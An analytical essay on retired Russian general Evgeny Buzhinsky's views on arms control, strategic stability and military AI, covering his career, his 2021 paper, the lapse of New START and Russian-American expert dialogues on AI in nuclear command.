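# Evgeny Buzhinsky on military AI and strategic stability

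## Buzhinsky's career and the arms control background

Evgeny Buzhinsky is a retired Russian lieutenant general who headed the Defence Ministry's International Treaties Department in the 2000s. Since 2014 he has chaired the Executive Board of the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute on nonproliferation and international security founded by Vladimir Orlov. He writes and speaks on arms control, missile defence, US-Russian relations, and how new military technologies, including artificial intelligence, affect nuclear deterrence. His name is Бужинский in Russian and appears in English as both Buzhinsky and Buzhinskiy.

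Buzhinsky's views matter mainly because of where he worked. He spent 17 years in the part of the ministry that prepares and defends Russia's position in arms control talks, and he now teaches the subject to younger Russian specialists. He has had no authority to speak for the Russian state since 2009. But he is one of the few people who have held such a post and talk in public, which makes him a useful source on how a Russian military negotiator thinks about AI near nuclear weapons.

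### From the General Staff to the PIR Center

Buzhinsky joined the armed forces in 1968. According to a biographical note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he graduated from the Military Institute of Foreign Languages in 1974 and the Frunze Military Academy in 1982, and served as an officer of the General Staff from 1976 to 1992. In 1992 he moved to the Defence Ministry's treaty department, where he rose from senior officer to head, which also made him deputy head of the ministry's Main Directorate of International Military Cooperation. He became a major general in 2000 and a lieutenant general in 2003, according to the European Leadership Network, a London-based security policy group, and left active duty in 2009.

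Documents place him in two sets of talks in 2007. In June he was a deputy head of the Russian delegation, under the diplomat Anatoly Antonov, at a Vienna conference on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited non-nuclear forces on the continent. The European security organisation OSCE gives his name and rank in its notice *Press conference with the Russian Delegation to the Extraordinary Conference* (2007). Russia had asked for the meeting, and the participants found no common ground for a joint statement, as OSCE's *Extraordinary Conference of States Parties to CFE Treaty ends in Vienna* (2007) reported. A month later President Vladimir Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation in the treaty.

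On 10 October Buzhinsky was on the Russian team at talks in Moscow about the American plan to put a missile defence radar in the Czech Republic and ten interceptors in Poland. A leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy Moscow (2007) lists him among the participants but attributes no statement to him.

Between the two meetings he briefed journalists as a ministry official. START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, was due to expire in December 2009, and Russia had proposed a simpler successor. DefenceTalk, a military news site, quoted him on the proposal as saying that "we should not allow a vacuum in the sphere of strategic arms control." He said the new treaty should confine each country's strategic forces to its own territory. He also said its text should fix the means of inspection and data exchange, because the treaty would lose its rationale without them. He said that Iran would pose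 no missile threat for 15 to 20 years, and offered the Americans the use of Russian-run radars to watch for one. All of this was government policy at the time, which Buzhinsky had to defend, so it may not reflect his private convictions.

His colleagues have since credited him with a part in "the most important negotiations" without naming them. It is doubtful that these included the talks that produced New START in 2010, though those are the obvious candidate. PIR Center's *Авторы Антологии «ПИР-Центр. Избранное. 1994-2024»* (2025), a set of biographies in Russian, identifies Antonov as the head of the delegation to those talks and mentions no role for Buzhinsky, who retired in the year they began.

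After leaving the army, he was deputy chief executive of the Vega Radio Engineering Corporation, a Russian defence electronics company, from 2009 to 2018. He also joined the PIR Center as a consultant in 2009 and later became its senior vice-president. In 2016 he took a post at Lomonosov Moscow State University, where he heads the Center for Applied Political-Military Research in the School of World Politics. He is also a professor at the Institute for Advanced Strategic Studies of the Higher School of Economics. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Vice-Presidents* lists him as one of several vice-presidents of the council, a foreign policy think tank. PIR Center's April notice, *Evgeny Buzhinskiy celebrates his 76th birthday* (2026), gives the university posts, the council vice-presidency and the PIR Center chairmanship as current.

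The biographies disagree on two dates. The Bulletin says Buzhinsky took over the treaties department in 2001, while the European Leadership Network and PIR Center's *Buzhinskiy, Evgeny P* say 2002. The PIR Center page also lists him as consultant and then senior vice-president until 2017, three years into his chairmanship, while the Russian biography and PIR Center's *Evgeny Buzhinsky celebrates his 70th birthday* (2020) give 2015 as the end date. His time as senior vice-president overlapped with his chairmanship of PIR Center on either date.

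He is also a television commentator in Russia. In PIR Center's *Evgeny Buzhinskiy celebrates his 75th birthday* (2025), Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel general, attributed Buzhinsky's popularity to his appearances on political talk shows, and another general, Vasily Lata, praised his commentary on the war in Ukraine as a contribution to victory. Birthday greetings are poor evidence of anyone's opinions, but these suggest that his colleagues see him as a loyal public voice, which is worth remembering when he addresses a foreign audience.

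### Why a doubtful second strike is dangerous

Strategic stability, the central idea in Buzhinsky's field, means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first, because the other side could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. This ability to retaliate is called second-strike capability.

Suppose that countries A and B have 100 missiles each, and that a surprise attack by A would destroy 90 of B's on the ground. If A also had a missile defence that could stop eight of the remaining ten, only two would get through. B's leaders know this in advance. If their radars show an incoming attack, they can fire all 100 missiles within minutes, or wait to see whether the alarm is real and risk being left with almost nothing. The weaker B's second strike, the riskier it is to wait, and the more likely a false alarm is to start a war. A's leaders know that B may fire early, which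 gives them a reason to fire even earlier. If half of B's missiles were on submarines that A could not find, B could wait to check the alarm, and both countries would be under less pressure to fire early.

The alarm in this example comes from early warning, meaning the satellites, radars and data processing that detect an incoming missile attack. B's leaders then respond through nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, computers and communications used to order, release or hold back nuclear weapons. Software that sorts sensor data faster might give leaders more time to think, but it might also produce a wrong assessment with high confidence. Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, are a separate matter, although they often come up in the same discussions. Most of the argument over them concerns conventional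 war, but they affect strategic stability when their targets are nuclear forces.

Russian officers worried about their second-strike capability long before AI became a factor. At talks in October 2007, General Yuriy Baluyevskiy, then chief of the General Staff, told the Americans that everything they were designing was aimed at Russia's "retaliatory nuclear capability", and that the ten interceptors planned for Poland could become 110 in the future. According to the U.S. Embassy Moscow cable, John Rood, who led the American side, replied that ten interceptors could not defeat thousands of warheads. He was right, and 110 could not have done so either. But interceptors would matter more after a first strike, so the dispute was less about them than about the weapons that might one day be used alongside them. If Russia had 1,550 warheads, the ceiling that New START later set, and lost nine in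 ten, it would have 155 left, and 110 interceptors would then make a large difference.

Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at Moscow's Institute of World Economy and International Relations, described the current version of the fear in *Trialogue Live*, a discussion held by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, two days before New START expired. In what he calls a "boogeyman scenario", the United States and its allies destroy many of Russia's strategic targets with non-nuclear and tactical nuclear weapons, use strategic nuclear weapons on what remains, and intercept whatever Russia manages to launch. AI would make all these systems work together. His example is a hypersonic vehicle that releases loitering munitions over an area, where they find a mobile missile launcher on their own. That would be an autonomous weapon used against a second-strike force. Stefanovich said he had once placed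 the scenario far in the future, and that he worries less about Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, because it is still far from reality. No one has shown that such a strike would work, but stability suffers if leaders in Moscow think it might.

Much of the discussion between Russians and Americans on these questions takes place in Track 2 dialogue, unofficial talks between private experts and former officials. Serving officials also join Track 1.5 talks, such as a March 2014 meeting in Glion, Switzerland, in which Buzhinsky took part. Rita Guenther, who has run expert talks with Russians for the US National Academies, told the Stimson Center audience that participants learn what the other side fears, explain their own government's thinking, and look for ways around particular problems. She added that someone who explains a government's policy does not necessarily endorse it,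 a caveat that applies to any retired general who takes part.

### The treaties and their end

Three treaties that once limited the forces behind these fears have ended. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept American and Soviet missile defences small, so that neither country could hope to blunt a retaliatory strike. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Draft Protocol to the ABM Treaty and Associated 'Talking Points'* shows that the Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty to allow 100 interceptors at one site, arguing that Russia could overwhelm such a limited defence. The Bush administration gave up on amending the treaty and left it in 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States said that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the treaty, while Russia insisted that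 the missile complied and refused to destroy it. Final talks in Beijing failed, as The Moscow Times' *Russia's Deputy Foreign Minister Says 'No Progress' on INF Talks* reported, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments extended it in 2021 for five years, the most that its text allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no other treaty has replaced it.

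Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the treaty's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump spoke well of the idea, but Washington had not formally answered when the treaty expired. That week, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described two countries living without arms control and said that Washington had declined to talk under current conditions. Russian officials blamed the United States, among them Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, in an interview summarised by Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*. Moscow's line has wavered, however. In May 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov declared the dialogue on strategic stability "closed"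 unless Washington changed its position, according to Aris (2026), in *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*. By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

The nearest thing to a successor is one sentence in the joint statement from a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in which Trump, Putin and China's president Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The statement set no date and, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), laid out no steps toward limits on arsenals. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and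 Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The vacuum that Buzhinsky warned of in 2007 has therefore lasted since February. This affects how to read his statements about AI and new weapons from before 2026, because he made them while a treaty, or at least its numerical limits, still held.

### What can count as Buzhinsky's view

The best evidence of Buzhinsky's views is what he has published or said under his own name since he retired, including a 2021 paper on arms control. These sources show what he was willing to defend in public at the time. They are weaker evidence of how strongly he holds a view or whether he still does, and an interviewer's question or a co-author may have shaped the wording.

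Buzhinsky was one of eight retired Russian and American generals who took part in a dialogue, but the report of that dialogue is weaker evidence of his views, even where it covers AI in more detail. A group's report sets out what its members were willing to accept. Unless it attributes a sentence to Buzhinsky, readers cannot tell whether he proposed it, argued against it or did not object to it.

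The PIR Center's publications on military AI and autonomous weapons are the weakest guide to Buzhinsky's own views, because a chairman need not agree with what the institute's writers argue. They do show which questions the institute took seriously while he chaired its board, and which arguments he probably encountered there.

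## Buzhinsky's own writings and remarks

A search in Russian and English found only one text in which Buzhinsky himself discusses AI, a four-page paper from January 2021, "U.S.-Russia arms control: where we are and where we are going". He wrote it for a seminar series run by PIR Center and CSIS, a Washington think tank, and it forms his half of Buzhinskiy and Stefanovich's *Future of arms control* (2021). Dmitry Stefanovich wrote the other half separately, so that half isn't evidence of Buzhinsky's views.

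Most of the paper is about treaties, and AI takes up only a few sentences. Buzhinsky cites AI as one reason the next treaty will be harder to write than the last.

### A race in quality

Buzhinsky wrote when New START had only weeks left to run. He says that a few months earlier he had been "absolutely sure" that the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty meant the end of nearly fifty years of nuclear arms control. Joe Biden's election gave him some hope of a five-year extension of New START, which the two governments agreed soon afterwards. He blames the Trump administration for the crisis. It had asked Russia to "freeze" its whole nuclear arsenal, which Buzhinsky took to mean declaring its non-strategic nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons that New START did not limit) and opening them to verification. It had also turned down Putin's offer of an unconditional one-year extension. He calls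 the outcome a pity, because arms control makes countries predictable to each other and helps keep defence spending down.

If the treaties end, Buzhinsky expects an uncontrolled race among several countries in nuclear and non-nuclear missiles, missile defences, cyber weapons and lasers. He thinks countries will compete on quality, since no one needs to store thousands of warheads again. He does not elaborate, but this fits the logic of second-strike capability. A country that can already retaliate gains little from another hundred warheads, while a better sensor or interceptor might take away its opponent's ability to retaliate.

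The prediction could prove wrong, because a race in quality can restart a race in numbers. If Russia feared that American interceptors would stop its surviving warheads, it could design a missile that evades them or, probably more quickly, put more warheads on its existing missiles. Buzhinsky was also writing while New START still capped the numbers, so the first real test of his forecast began only when the treaty expired in February 2026.

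### The price of limits on shorter-range weapons

Buzhinsky accepts that New START "probably" covered 45% of Russia's nuclear arsenal and 92% of America's. If each country had exactly the 1,550 warheads that the treaty allowed, Russia's total would be about 3,440, with some 1,890 outside the treaty, and America's would be about 1,685, with 135 outside it. A common ceiling of 1,700 on all warheads would then force Russia to scrap about half its arsenal, while the United States would not have to scrap any. This is only an illustration, since the treaty's ceiling did not count warheads in storage.

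He answers that both governments knew about this asymmetry from the start. The United States holds more strategic weapons than Russia and far fewer non-strategic ones, while Russia uses its non-strategic weapons for regional deterrence. He thinks a new agreement cannot include non-strategic weapons unless the United States addresses Russian concerns about missile defence and space-based weapons. Among these concerns he also lists prompt global strike, the American plan for hitting distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons, and the use of cyber tools against strategic forces.

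The link makes sense as a bargain, because Russia would be giving up weapons in which it has a large lead, and the United States can only offer things in which it leads in return. Missile defence also matters for a reason that Buzhinsky doesn't state. With fewer short-range weapons, Russia would rely more on its strategic missiles and would care more about whether they got through. Russia's neighbours could object that short-range nuclear weapons threaten them whatever happens to American interceptors. The link also makes agreement less likely, because the talks could fail over any item that Moscow adds.

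He is more relaxed about Russia's new strategic weapons. He expects Washington to demand limits on the Poseidon underwater drone and the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile, and thinks "tradeoffs" can settle the matter. He is less sure that Washington will want limits on hypersonic weapons, since it has several hypersonic programmes of its own.

Buzhinsky concludes that arms control is "no longer about numbers of generally similar weapons" but about the capabilities of very different systems. Negotiators could once compare missiles with missiles, but there is no agreed way to weigh a short-range warhead against an interceptor, or either of them against a cyber weapon. He thinks verifying an agreement that covers such different systems would be enormously difficult, "if at all possible".

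This part of the argument draws partly on an article in The Washington Quarterly by Dmitri Trenin, then director of the Carnegie Moscow Center. Footnotes credit the article for the passage on verification and for a passage on transparency at the end. They don't show where the borrowing begins, so the line about "similar weapons", just before the first footnote, may also be Trenin's. The sentences on AI have no footnote.

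### Four objections to including China

The Trump administration wanted China in the next treaty. Buzhinsky thinks that Chinese participation will depend on relations between Washington and Beijing, and he gives four arguments against a three-way agreement:

- Deterrence does not work multilaterally, because each nuclear country has its own opponents to deter. A treaty that included China would have to include India, and then Pakistan.
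- Talks would therefore need at least seven countries, and the others would have to recognise India and Pakistan as nuclear states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- The United States and Russia still hold 92% of the world's nuclear weapons, so they cannot persuade anyone else to reduce before they come down further themselves.
- Countries differ too much in what they disclose. The United States and Russia declare their weapons and verify each other's figures. Britain, France and China declare totals that nobody verifies, India and Pakistan declare nothing, and Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has any.

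The argument from arsenal size seems to me the strongest, though it weakens as China adds warheads. The argument from deterrence proves less than Buzhinsky wants, because countries can accept limits on weapons that they also aim at a country outside the treaty. The Soviet Union did this in the INF Treaty of 1987, when it gave up missiles that could also reach China. Buzhinsky is blunter about transparency than one might expect of a retired Russian general. He writes that China had declared 300 warheads for twenty years and that the figure is "not trustworthy".

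Buzhinsky was arguing against a treaty with numerical limits, and this does not rule out the dialogue that the three countries' leaders promised in Shenzhen.

### AI against submarines and command systems

Buzhinsky sees "a great deal of uncertainty" about how technological breakthroughs will affect nuclear deterrence. He names precision non-nuclear and hypersonic weapons, strike drones, directed-energy weapons and artificial intelligence, among other technologies that can undermine command, control, communications, intelligence and critical infrastructure. PIR Center (2021) presented this as one of the paper's four key findings. He does not explain how AI would undermine a command system.

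He then gives two examples of how an enemy might weaken a country's nuclear deterrent before a war turned nuclear. The enemy could use new technologies, "digital or otherwise", to attack the satellites that nuclear command depends on. Breakthroughs in AI and sensors could also threaten the survival of nuclear-armed submarines.

The submarine claim is the more serious one, because submarines let a country wait out a doubtful alarm. They survive because the ocean is large and the traces they leave are faint. A single underwater microphone may pick up a sound too weak to distinguish from the noise of passing ships, but software that compared thousands of such recordings over several days might find a submarine's track. This is presumably what Buzhinsky means by combining AI with sensors, though he does not say so explicitly.

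An attacker would have to find every submarine at about the same time. Suppose a country keeps six at sea and an attacker has an 80% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so at least one would probably survive to retaliate. At 95% for each submarine, the chance of finding all six rises to about 74%, which still leaves a one-in-four risk of nuclear retaliation. The calculation assumes that finding one submarine does not help to find the next, but a real breakthrough might well expose the whole fleet at once.

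This may be why Buzhinsky does not predict a surprise attack. He says that no adversary would "wake up" one day and decide to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, since a failed attempt could bring nuclear retaliation. Instead, he expects the breakthroughs to make "big and rapid leaps" in the escalation of a conflict more likely. He does not describe the steps in between, but suppose that one country loses a missile submarine and a communications satellite in the same week of a conventional war. Its leaders can treat the losses as part of the conventional fighting if they trust their remaining submarines to stay hidden. But if they believe that AI has made the oceans transparent, they may conclude that a disarming strike has begun and act before they lose more.

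Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general and specialist in strategic weapons, is more optimistic. He argues that nuclear deterrence will survive the new technologies because they improve stealth and protection as well as detection. Software that picks a submarine out of background noise can also show the submarine's crew which noises give it away, and engineers can use AI to find weak points in a command network before an enemy does.

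I find Dvorkin more persuasive about whether a disarming strike would work, because the defender needs only a few submarines to survive. His argument is weaker on timing, since detection may improve before submarines become quieter. A navy keeps its submarines for decades and can quieten them only slowly, while an opponent can install better software on existing sensors much faster. His argument also does less to answer Buzhinsky's point about escalation, because leaders may lose confidence in a fleet that is still safe and act on that belief.

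Recent research supports Buzhinsky more on command systems than on submarines. Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, expects AI to improve the analysis of data from satellites, radars and early warning systems, which would help with both finding targets and "counter-reconnaissance". He thinks none of these technologies can be classed as simply stabilising or destabilising, because almost every move prompts a countermove. This is close to Dvorkin's position. But he sees strikes on the systems that control nuclear forces, on the ground and in orbit, as the greatest threat where space and cyber security overlap. He writes that these systems are well protected but originated before there was any infrastructure in space. He also holds that the perceived scale of a threat largely decides whether it destabilises, which supports Buzhinsky on escalation,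 but he does not discuss submarines.

Experts disagree about whether AI could find and destroy an entire arsenal. In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say a state with that power would be unrivalled in its ability to threaten and coerce its adversaries, but they leave open whether advances in AI will give any state that power.

In Buzhinsky's examples, the attacker has the new technology. He does not discuss a country putting AI into its own early warning or nuclear command, or software raising a false alarm, though much of the current debate concerns these risks. They dominate the introduction to the roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which lists miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and escalation that bypasses human checks. The introduction adds that the risks may change as people gain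 experience with the systems.

The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, an informal body of former ministers, officers and experts, has taken up the same concern. In its *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), the signatories, who did not include Buzhinsky, warned that AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could increase the risk of nuclear use. They asked every nuclear-armed country to strengthen its safeguards against mistaken launches, which requires no treaty or verification.

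Stefanovich discusses AI in a country's own command systems. He considers American pressure for "meaningful human control" over nuclear command rather cynical, because the United States is itself interested in using AI there. Nothing indicates whether Buzhinsky shares this opinion.

### A new treaty, and restraint until then

Buzhinsky wants the United States and Russia to explore a bilateral, legally binding and comprehensive successor to New START. The treaty, perhaps supplemented by less formal arrangements, would have to cover non-strategic nuclear weapons, missile defences, non-nuclear strike weapons, means of attack in space and cyberspace, and "any innovative weapons systems". He does not mention AI here, but it could fall under the last item.

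It is hard to see how such a treaty would limit AI. In his half of the issue, Stefanovich proposes that negotiators prioritize only weapons that, among other things, exist in physical form and so can be monitored. Inspectors can count submarines and launchers, but not improvements to the software that processes sonar data. In 2007, as a ministry official, Buzhinsky insisted that a treaty without inspections and data exchange would lose its rationale. By that standard, a limit on military software would hardly be worth signing. Negotiators might do better to restrict the forces that use the software, for example by keeping anti-submarine forces out of agreed areas, but Buzhinsky does not propose this.

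He accepts that a treaty may be a long way off and suggests three things to do in the meantime. First, seminars and briefings can teach each country what the other wants and fears, even if they do not produce restraint. Second, countries can practise restraint, which he calls "absolutely rational" even when only one country does it, because he considers anything beyond the needs of deterrence useless and provocative. His examples of such excess are bomber patrols near an opponent's borders and large surprise exercises, both of which Russia has conducted regularly. Third, countries can disclose more about their forces, unilaterally if need be, as long as this does not weaken deterrence. He credits this passage on transparency to Trenin.

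With no treaty in force, these modest suggestions are now the more usable part of the paper. They would also suit AI better than numerical limits, because a government can explain how its officers use software in early warning without handing over the software. Stefanovich recommended that kind of openness in 2025, but Buzhinsky's proposal is general, and he does not apply it to AI.

### Other statements, before and after 2022

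Before the paper, Buzhinsky signed the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Dialogue Among Governments to Address Cyber Threats to Nuclear Facilities*, an undated statement about a related danger. The signatories warned that a cyberattack could cause a false warning of a missile attack or penetrate nuclear command and control, and they asked governments to work out "rules of the road".

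His name also appears with a follow-up, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Cooperation among Governments to Address Cyber Threats* (2019), although the signatory list there is headed with the title of a companion statement. The follow-up suggests an agreement to refrain from cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems. Neither statement mentions AI. Dozens of others also signed, so the wording may not be his.

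The search found no statement by Buzhinsky himself on lethal autonomous weapons, on the use of AI in early warning, or on Perimeter, the Russian automatic system for controlling nuclear forces, also known as Dead Hand. The only material it found on drones was the mention of strike drones in the 2021 paper. PIR Center's *Unrecognized threats of military robots* (2017), an account of a round table on autonomous weapons, does not name him among the speakers. The search did not cover Russian news or television, where he often appears, so he may well have spoken on any of these subjects.

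For the same reason, it is impossible to say whether his view of AI changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. According to PIR Center (2023), he attended the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, as a member of the Russian delegation in October 2023. This report has no record of what he said there.

Buzhinsky is also not among the signatories of the Euro-Atlantic group's later statements. *Shrinking the Zone of Confrontation and Competition* (2024) warns that AI and other new technologies could "dangerously compress decision time", and *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (2025) says that AI has compounded the risk of nuclear war. The war is a likelier explanation for his absence than any view about AI, because he was already missing from *Advancing Global Nuclear "Fail-Safe"* (2023), which does not mention AI, and so was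 Andrey Kortunov, another Russian listed in 2019.

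## The dialogue of retired Russian and American generals

In 2020 and 2021 Buzhinsky took part in an unofficial dialogue between four retired Russian and four retired American generals. The dialogue's report contains more advice about AI than he has published himself, including advice against using AI in nuclear command.

The EastWest Institute, an American organisation that ran unofficial diplomacy, started the U.S.-Russia Military-to-Military Dialogue in 2020. The institute closed at the end of that year, and the project and its staff moved to the Stimson Center. Vladimir Ivanov, the project's director, wanted it to narrow the gap that opened when official military ties broke down, which he dates to 2016. The Russian participants were Buzhinsky, Vladimir Dvorkin, Viktor Yesin and Pavel Zolotarev, a former deputy chief of staff of Russia's Defence Council. The American participants were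 John Abizaid, a former head of US Central Command; George Casey, a former Army chief of staff; Karl Eikenberry, a former ambassador to Afghanistan; and Curtis Scaparrotti, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe.

The generals met four times, always online and sometimes without every member present. EastWest Institute's *EWI Convenes First Meeting of Track 2 U.S.-Russia Military-to-Military Dialogue* lists three generals from each country at the first meeting, on 5 October 2020. They discussed arms control, nonproliferation and emerging technologies, and agreed that their militaries communicated less than during the Cold War. The third meeting took place on 21 June 2021, five days after Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva. It touched on new threats to strategic stability, according to Stimson Center (2021), but neither that notice nor the EastWest Institute's mentions AI.

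### The advice on AI and cyberattacks

*U.S.-Russia Military-to-Military Dialogue* (Ivanov, Stepanova and colleagues, 2022) sets out the results. The report is dated February 2022, the month of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nataliya Stepanova, a researcher at Moscow's Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies, wrote the overview of the discussions.

Stepanova discusses AI in one paragraph. She writes that AI is already transforming intelligence gathering, that its use for disinformation is a significant threat, and that companies are far ahead of governments in applying it. She recommends against using AI to manage critical infrastructure, especially nuclear command and control, because AI is unpredictable.

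She does not say how far the advice extends. It clearly rules out software that would release weapons or transmit launch orders. It might also rule out software that only sorts radar data for an officer, since a wrong assessment can mislead the people who give the orders, but early warning is not strictly part of command and control. Militaries are more likely to want this second kind of software.

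Stepanova also calls fully autonomous systems "utterly undesirable", by which she means systems that choose targets, fight without human intervention and keep operating for a long time. Her position is stricter than that of the Russian government, which opposes an immediate ban on autonomous weapons. But neither piece of advice appears in the list of "actionable ideas" at the end of her section on technology. There she recommends that governments make detailed plans for new technologies, preferably with other countries, and agree on a definition of hypersonic weapons.

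Her proposals on cyberattacks are more developed. She suggests governments first find out how vulnerable their strategic infrastructure is. Each could then refrain from interfering with the other's command and early warning systems, and make its own nuclear forces less dependent on computer networks. She also wants the two militaries to notify each other before exercises in cyberspace.

The most concrete idea is a virtual centre for exchanging data. Russia and the United States signed a memorandum in 2000 to set up such a centre in Moscow, but it proved unviable. Stepanova proposes reviving it online and inviting China, Britain and France. If Russian radars detected an unexplained missile launch, American officers could report at once that it was a research rocket, which would give Russia's leaders a reason to wait. But the report would help only if Moscow believed it, and a real attacker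 would send the same message. Hackers could also break into an online centre, and a forged warning sent through it could be worse than no warning.

### Whose advice it is

Stepanova says in a footnote that the framing of these ideas is her own and represents no participant's position, and that she also drew on more detailed suggestions from Russian and American experts. Ivanov writes in the introduction that the participants were "roughly on the same page" on most issues, but he lists the regulation of new warfare technologies among the subjects that needed more discussion. The advice on AI belongs to that subject, so the eight generals may not have agreed on it.

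The overview's position on arms control differs from the one Buzhinsky had published a year earlier. Stepanova recommends a common ceiling on all nuclear weapons, including non-strategic ones, and lists missile defence as a separate topic for discussion. Buzhinsky had made American concessions on missile defence a condition for including non-strategic weapons. If the overview departs from his position on the subject he knows best, it may also do so on AI. His 2021 paper does not settle this, because a country could fear AI-enabled attacks on its command system and still want to use AI in that system.

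The report also has five signed annexes, none by Buzhinsky, which are much better evidence of their authors' opinions than the main text. In his annex, Dvorkin argues that deterrence is durable.

### Perimeter and the objection to AI

Stepanova attributes one statement in the overview slightly more firmly, writing that "the Russian side" described the automatic system Perimeter as not exposed to cyber threats, but she does not name the speaker. Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces, and Dvorkin, who once headed a Defence Ministry research institute, seem likelier sources than Buzhinsky, who spent his career working on treaties.

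Perimeter is meant to make retaliation possible even if a first strike kills the leadership. In the usual public description, leaders activate it during a crisis. It then checks for signs of nuclear explosions on Russian territory and for contact with the high command. If it detects explosions and contact is lost, special rockets can take off and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on whether a duty crew must approve this last step.

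One can advise against AI in nuclear command and still rely on Perimeter, because Perimeter, as described, follows fixed rules. Engineers write down the conditions, and anyone with access to the design can work out what the system will do when they are met. In machine learning, engineers train software on examples, and the resulting rule is spread over millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Such software can behave unexpectedly when its inputs are unlike its training examples. Since no country has recorded a large nuclear attack, the examples would have to come from simulations. Stepanova objects to unpredictability, which is a much greater problem with machine learning than with fixed rules.

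A system that follows its launch rules exactly can still start a nuclear war by mistake. Suppose that it launches only if three separate signs of attack appear, and that each appears in error on one day in a hundred. If the errors are independent, all three will coincide on one day in a million. In a conventional war they would not be independent, because a single strike might cut communications, shake the ground and destroy sensors, producing all three signs at once.

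Perimeter also conflicts with what Stepanova writes about autonomous systems, where her concern is the absence of human intervention. The conflict is small if a crew must approve the launch, but if no crew is needed, Perimeter comes close to what she calls utterly undesirable, however predictable its rules are.

Perimeter's defenders can answer that leaders who trust it to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. This is a good argument for guaranteed retaliation, but hidden submarines offer the same guarantee with people in charge of the weapons. The argument is also weaker if Perimeter can misidentify a conventional attack as nuclear.

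Outsiders cannot check the claim that Perimeter is immune to cyberattacks, and Russia would gain from having others believe it. An old system with its own communications would be hard to reach through the internet, but an attacker might still get in through replacement parts, maintenance equipment or a disloyal technician. Russia's military leadership has sounded less confident about nuclear command in general. In another annex, Natalia Romashkina, a specialist in information security, quotes Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, telling foreign military attachés in December 2020 that the risk of incidents from interference with nuclear control systems was growing.

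### The seminars with CSIS

PIR Center and CSIS, the Washington think tank for whose seminars Buzhinsky wrote his 2021 paper, held four online discussions between 12 November and 9 December 2020. Buzhinsky is one of six named authors of the joint report, so his part in these results is better documented than his part in the generals' dialogue. *The Future of U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (Conley, Orlov and colleagues, 2021) recommended legally binding treaties where verification is possible, above all for the number of nuclear warheads and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. For cyber operations, space and AI, where verification is harder, it suggested codes of conduct, norms and other non-binding arrangements.

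This appears to be the most specific proposal for governing AI that Buzhinsky has put his name to. It fits his own paper, which allowed for less formal arrangements alongside a treaty. But it is modest, since the report gives no example of a norm for AI and summarises the views of a group whose members disagreed.

The report is clearer about cyberattacks. Its summary says that Russia and the United States must agree to give up cyber operations against nuclear command and missile warning systems. Some participants wanted to make this a priority. Others on the American side worried that Russia would use cyberattacks early in a war to deny its opponent an advantage. The report also recommends separating attacks on strategic systems from ordinary espionage and hacking, so that talks on those attacks could begin while espionage and hacking continued. This would be difficult in practice, because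 an officer who finds foreign code in a command network may not be able to tell whether it is meant to steal information or disable the system.

Buzhinsky's arguments are recognisable in the passage on China, which repeats his point about India and Pakistan, but not in the passages on AI.

The two institutes had also met in Moscow on 10 and 11 December 2019. The subjects included AI's effect on strategic stability, and Buzhinsky gave a short presentation, according to PIR Center (2019). The notice does not give the presentation's topic.

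### Contacts after the invasion

The Stimson Center had planned a second phase of the generals' dialogue for 2022 and 2023, with expert working groups, publications and webinars, but it probably did not take place. The center's *U.S.-Russia Military to Military Dialogue* (August 2022) said that most of the activities meant to reduce tensions had stopped since the war began. The center's page on its Russia programme does not mention a second phase. In 2025 the center took over a different project, the Trialogue, which brings together American, Russian and Chinese experts.

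Buzhinsky continued to meet Americans, joining a Track 1.5 roundtable near Geneva in June 2023 with participants from RAND, CSIS and other American organisations. He said afterwards that everyone understood the need to resume the strategic dialogue (PIR Center, 2023). The listed topics included arms control, nuclear testing and weapons in space, but not AI.

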